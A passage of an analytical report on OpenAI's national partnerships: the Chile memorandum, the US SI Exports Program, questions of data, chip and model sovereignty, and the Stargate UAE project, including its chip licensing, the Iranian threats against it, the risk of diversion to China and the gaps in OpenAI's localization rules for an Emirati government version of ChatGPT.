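| Estonia | 2025 | ChatGPT access in schools | Not stated | In use, January 2026 |
| Australia | 2025 | Data center, training | Not stated | A$7 billion campus planned, January 2026 |
| Singapore | May 2026 | AI lab, training | Memorandum with a S$300 million commitment | Launched in May 2026 |
| Malta | May 2026 | ChatGPT access | Not stated | Agreed in May 2026 |
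| Chile | November 2026 | Training, start-up support | No | Work plan still to come |

### From building to adoption

By January 2026 the program had a new head, the former British finance minister George Osborne, and a new emphasis. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) announced initiatives in education, health, job skills, disaster response, cybersecurity and support for start-ups. OpenAI still wanted data centers, and Osborne has courted Canada for them, but most of the new initiatives require no construction. They also cost OpenAI much less than a data center campus and can lead to sales, which would appeal to a company that soon cut its spending plans.

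Osborne bases his case for the change on what OpenAI calls the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. To measure it, OpenAI counted the tokens its models wrote while reasoning for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all have the same access to reasoning models. The user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Across more than 70 countries, people in the leading countries used three times as many as people in the lagging ones.

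These figures measure how much work the model does rather than how much the user gains. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticizes OpenAI for treating the two as equivalent and argues that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The report's evidence on productivity includes a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The survey does not show whether the features saved the time or whether people whose work suited AI were more likely to use them. A large gap between the heaviest users and the median is also normal for many products, so the sevenfold difference is weak evidence that typical users are missing out.

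OpenAI partly concedes another problem with the comparison between countries. Where $20 a month is a large share of income, subscribers are likely to be unusually intensive users. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, which OpenAI takes as a sign that advanced use is not confined to rich countries. But a small group of committed subscribers in each country could produce the same result, so the numbers are weak evidence of which governments need help.

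### Chile and the American export program

OpenAI announced an agreement with Chile on November 17, 2026, after Altman and Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, had signed a three-page memorandum. The memorandum commits neither side to investment, minimum purchases or infrastructure in Chile, and any services will need a separate contract, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *Así es el acuerdo entre OpenAI y el MinCiencia que firmó Lincolao* (2026), which carries a report by the newspaper El Mercurio. Lincolao called Chile the first Latin American country to work directly with OpenAI in this way, although OpenAI had listed Argentina as a partner in January.

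OpenAI and the Chilean ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's administrative work, train civil servants and support start-ups. CNN Chile's *Ministra Lincolao y CEO de OpenAI firman acuerdo* says the training may cover how to check AI's results and protect sensitive information. A joint committee expects to meet monthly to set priorities, which gives OpenAI regular access to the ministry before it has sold anything under the agreement.

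The US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program, in which OpenAI is an "anchor partner", supports the agreement. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's term for AI. In November 2026 the department picked 33 groups of companies, each with a package that runs from hardware to applications. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), American diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and the chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From November 30, companies could also apply for help with single deals without offering a full package.

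"Coordination with the US government" now involves more than licenses, because Washington helps sell the products it regulates. Critics of the program doubt that it adds much. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use it as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Chile's memorandum illustrates the concern, since it includes no chips and so gives officials no chip exports to speed up. A government that wants large numbers of chips may deal with Washington directly. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) describes an agreement with the Qatari government that allows exports worth tens of billions of dollars.

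### Who controls what

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promises to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Sovereignty and coordination with the U.S. government are in tension, and how much they conflict depends on whether sovereignty means control of the building, the data, the chips or the model.

Partner countries have the most control over the data centre building. A local company, such as G42 in the UAE or NEXTDC in Australia, usually develops it, and it is subject to local law. If OpenAI left, the country would still have the building and its power supply.

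Control of the data depends on contracts and on which company holds it. Chile's memorandum leaves data processing terms to future contracts, and the opposition deputy Gael Yeomans has asked whether OpenAI will have access to Chileans' data and for what purpose. In Germany, OpenAI plans to offer its tools to government agencies through a cloud run with the software company SAP, under strict German standards. Storing data locally helps, but under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can use a warrant to demand data that an American company controls, even on servers abroad. Companies can challenge such orders in court, but the law gives foreign governments some of the same reasons for caution that Lehane raised about DeepSeek.

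A partner may own the chips but not be free to decide who uses them. The US government can refuse to license the next shipment. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to American chips in third countries, meant to stop restricted users from renting computing power on chips they cannot import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A data center operator in a partner country therefore has to apply American policy to its own customers.

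OpenAI keeps control of the model. Kwon said of the division of labor, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." A government can ask for adaptations and choose where to use ChatGPT, but it does not receive the parameters of OpenAI's closed models and cannot keep running them if OpenAI withdraws.

Critics fear that this arrangement will turn into dependence. The Chilean computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates asked whether Chile wanted to depend on a company whose ethics he considers poor. El Mostrador's opinion article *OpenAI en Chile* (2026) argues that the hurry to modernize the state could give a corporation too much influence over priorities that public decisions should set. Supporters such as the conservative deputy Eduardo Cretton answer that the state is slow and needs the help. Chile can still withdraw easily because it has bought nothing under the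 memorandum. Withdrawing will become harder if civil servants learn their work on one company's tools and ministries build their procedures around those tools.

OpenAI replies that partners can shape their own future in AI without building a rival to ChatGPT, which would cost too much for most countries. That is a fair point about the most advanced models, but governments have other options. In February 2026 Chile launched Latam-GPT, an open-source model trained on Latin American data. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, presented it as a step toward sovereignty. A regional model like this can be useful in a public office without matching ChatGPT at everything.

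G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, suggested a similar compromise on stage with Kwon in May 2025. He said countries could use open-source models for some purposes, including government services, when the alternatives cost too much. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. OpenAI has released such models, as have DeepSeek and Alibaba. On this measure, a downloaded Chinese model gives a government more control than a ChatGPT subscription does.

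## What is Stargate UAE, and does it fit OpenAI's idea of democratic AI?

Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced in May 2025, is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi. SiliconANGLE (2025) compares that capacity to the electricity use of about 700,000 homes. The United Arab Emirates is OpenAI's first partner under OpenAI for Countries, and the hardest to reconcile with the word "democratic". Its citizens cannot vote out their hereditary rulers, and its laws restrict speech.

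### The deal of May 2025

The cluster is the first phase of a larger project between the two governments. On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, they unveiled plans for the UAE–US AI Campus, a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of data centers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would be the largest AI campus outside the United States. American cloud companies could use it to serve people living within 2,000 miles, who make up nearly half of the world's population.

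G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the company. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, while Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco supplies security and networking, according to the data center directory Baxtel. SoftBank is also a partner, with no stated role. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

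In exchange, OpenAI said, the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports a wider rule, under which the UAE invests a dollar for every dollar's worth of chips it receives. The UAE had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but had not divided the sum among specific projects. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), adds that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. It is unclear whether this covers open-weight Chinese models.

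OpenAI wrote that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", giving people "the ability to access" its technology. Some reports claimed that every resident would also get a free subscription to ChatGPT Plus, but OpenAI announced no such offer and mentioned neither Plus nor a price. OpenAI did agree with Malta on free Plus accounts a year later.

### Chips and construction

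No chips arrived under the deal for a year. The Trump administration had scrapped the diffusion rule just before the president's visit. But Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* explains that older rules still required government approval for every chip sale to the UAE, and approvals came slowly.

The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. By early October 2025 the Commerce Department had issued the first licenses, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. They went to American customers with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, and G42 got none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). On November 19 the department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of its planned yearly share.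 The first shipment reached the UAE in May 2026, according to the Emirati ambassador in Washington, cited in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, made licensing much easier on July 10, 2026. It lets the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. For G42 and Core42, this approval expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies or apply again.

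G42 began building Stargate UAE in 2025, and OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. As of late November 2026, there was no public evidence that they had. On November 23, Epoch AI put the site's power at zero and projected 200 megawatts for December 1. Both numbers are estimates, because Epoch's latest detailed satellite image was a year old and showed two partly built halls. Epoch based the projection on a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late. Epoch does not expect the site to reach its full gigawatt until about January 2028.

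In June, the first phase was still officially expected to start operating before the end of 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) said on November 17 only that the 200 megawatts were "supposed to be live this year". The size of the first phase is also uncertain, since Middle East AI News gives 250 megawatts and notes that officials have mentioned 300 and 500.

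### The Iran war

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran's armed forces then threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April they released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war.

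Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising the plan for the whole campus. Four of its six anonymous sources expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, and interceptors for drones and missiles. They might also put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The sources expected the first phase to continue with extra protection against air attack.

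G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Neither reply contradicts Reuters, because the first phase could go ahead while the other 4 gigawatts move elsewhere. But Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and the schedule.

### The Abu Dhabi agreements of November 2026

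The war did not stop OpenAI from expanding its business in the UAE. On November 2, 2026, Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and OpenAI signed four agreements with organizations in the emirate. The state news agency's account, in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), describes them all:

- The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations.
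- Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use them to find investments and assess risks.
- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to spread its technology in government, business and education.
- The Abu Dhabi government is translating some of its rules into a form that AI can read, so that models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates.

The permit project bears most directly on how the state treats people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that a pilot is already running on food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decisions. The models run on chips in Emirati data centers, but the state news agency does not name Stargate UAE, so this does not show that the cluster is working.

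Abu Dhabi has also invested in OpenAI. MGX bought shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion, and Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a further round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI therefore has strong financial reasons to avoid a dispute with the government whose use of AI it is supposed to limit.

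### Could the chips or models reach China?

By 2024, officials in Washington feared that China could obtain restricted chips through the Middle East, and ThePrint reported that G42 was a focus of this concern because of its historic ties to China. The most serious allegation came out later. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) recounts a Financial Times report on a 2022 US intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped improve two Chinese missiles. G42 calls this "false and defamatory", and outsiders cannot judge the dispute without the underlying intelligence.

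G42 has made large concessions since then. According to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, G42 removed Huawei equipment in 2024 in exchange for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centers. Its executives have reportedly explored selling a majority stake to American companies, and such a sale could secure G42's chip supply after April 2027.

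OpenAI's security paper of May 2025 deals mainly with the risk of model theft. OpenAI promised hardware-based protection and encryption, and said nobody would get access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It also said it would assess the risks of each new model before deployment, since some models may be too dangerous for certain locations. This last promise could be the most effective, because a model's parameters can't be stolen from a data center if they were never stored there. But OpenAI named no outside auditor, set no measurable standard and did not say which models it would keep out of Abu Dhabi.

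The US government's conditions deal mainly with the chips. The 2025 framework reserves the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and requires stricter checks on customers. Under the July rule, exporters must verify that the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the country. The State Department says G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", its controlled setting for American technology, is already operational (Bloomberg Government, *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting*, 2026).

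However, the July rule also removed the review of individual sales, which had let officials stop a shipment before it left. They now have to rely more on enforcement after delivery, and The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the head of the responsible bureau considers its enforcement understaffed. Smuggling thousands of chips out of a monitored campus would be hard to hide, but officials could more easily miss a Chinese customer who rents computing power through an intermediary.

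Outsiders can check little of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as additional independent evidence of where data centers are. Images can also show construction, but not who uses the chips or whether a copy of a model has left the building. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 without listing them, and Hawkins's sources in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* declined to describe them. The war has reduced visibility further. Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* now withholds locations in the region from the public, and underground halls would be harder to see from space.

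Another worry is that strategic computing power will sit in a foreign country even if nothing leaks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*, says the July rule "poses massive national security risks" and will move the world's largest data centers from the United States to the UAE. The matching investment partly answers him because it also pays for capacity in America. The plan to reserve four-fifths of the chips for companies other than G42 is also a partial answer, but those chips would still be in the UAE. In a serious dispute, Washington could stop new shipments and OpenAI could withdraw its models, but neither could easily recover chips already installed. OpenAI's own security paper lists keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America as one of its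 principles.

### Testing the project against OpenAI's definition

The project partly meets OpenAI's condition that people choose and direct how they work with AI. People in the UAE can use ChatGPT, and Gulf News reports that 70.1% of the working-age population uses AI, the highest rate in the world. But they cannot direct it freely on subjects that Emirati law restricts.

There is no evidence that the UAE has used OpenAI's technology for repression, and checking food imports is ordinary administration. But people in the UAE have few ways to find out or object if this changes. Officials must oversee the permit system, but voters cannot remove the rulers those officials answer to. The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in an Abu Dhabi newspaper, argues that advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce each other. That may well be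 true, but a reliable government can still use AI to increase its control.

The project provides only part of the free market in OpenAI's definition. American companies can compete with each other in the UAE, since the July rule also covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. But the UAE's promise to cut AI ties restricts Chinese competitors, and the national security adviser controls the company that builds the campus and helps sell OpenAI's products. In June 2026, OpenAI used "democratic" to mean that public institutions oversee AI companies. The project fits this meaning less well, because the public does not elect the government that runs those institutions.

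### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

In February 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI and G42 were building a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials confirmed that it was for the government's use. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That claim comes from a single anonymous source and does not show that OpenAI agreed.

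OpenAI would adapt an existing model for this with further training, for example to make it fluent in the local dialect, rather than train a new one. The public would still get the global ChatGPT, but it would omit content that Emirati law prohibits and tell users when it did so.

The same day, OpenAI published its rules for localization, the adaptation of a model to a country's language, laws and culture. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows localization to change language and tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected response must state what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT must also mark any information it adds.

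These rules have two large gaps. The first is an exception for local law. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, says localization should never override its binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a country bans criticism of its rulers, ChatGPT can leave that criticism out. The answer may then favor the government even if every sentence in it is accurate. A notice that something is missing is much better than silent censorship, but the answer still lacks the balance that OpenAI promised.

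The other gap is that the promises on transparency and localization cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) encourages but does not require outside developers and administrators of organizations' ChatGPT accounts to follow these principles. A version for Emirati officials could easily fall outside the promises. OpenAI's bans on persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation cover every deployment, so they would still apply. Whether they would prevent a chatbot from favoring the monarchy depends on what OpenAI counts as manipulation.

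If OpenAI accepted such a political line, it would weaken one of its main complaints about Chinese AI, that DeepSeek's models repeat the Communist Party's narratives. The Emirati version would reach far fewer people, and OpenAI would still offer the global one. But like DeepSeek's models, the Emirati version would present a government's preferred view as an answer.

### Keeping China out

OpenAI's executives defend engagement by arguing that countries will otherwise build on Chinese technology. Altman's "no third option" and Lehane's call to win diffusion both rest on this idea, and the security paper presents American AI as an alternative to versions that governments would use "to consolidate power". Similarly, The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports* reports that Trump officials want to use the deal to shut China out of the Middle East.

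The UAE is good evidence that engagement can change a country's suppliers. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and accepted American monitoring, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. OpenAI deserves only part of the credit. G42 gave up Huawei in exchange for Microsoft's money a year before Stargate UAE, and Washington had most of the leverage because it controlled the chips.

But this defense supports the label "US-aligned" much better than "democratic", because a country can change its suppliers without changing how it treats its citizens. The Commerce Department's reasons for the July rule also fit "US-aligned": the UAE's help against Iran, its trade, its investment in the United States and its export controls. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chipmaker Cerebras, told Bloomberg in an article carried by The Edge Singapore that the policy keeps "those who support our values" within the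 American technology ecosystem. However, loyalty to the United States is the only value that the deal clearly tests.

Engagement could still have a democratic benefit if it gave people in the UAE more freedom than a Chinese supplier would. The most likely example is ChatGPT's notices about omitted content, which reveal where the state has intervened. A stronger case would need evidence that OpenAI had refused an Emirati request or won people more freedom to speak, but the public record of the partnership so far mostly covers chips, buildings and contracts.
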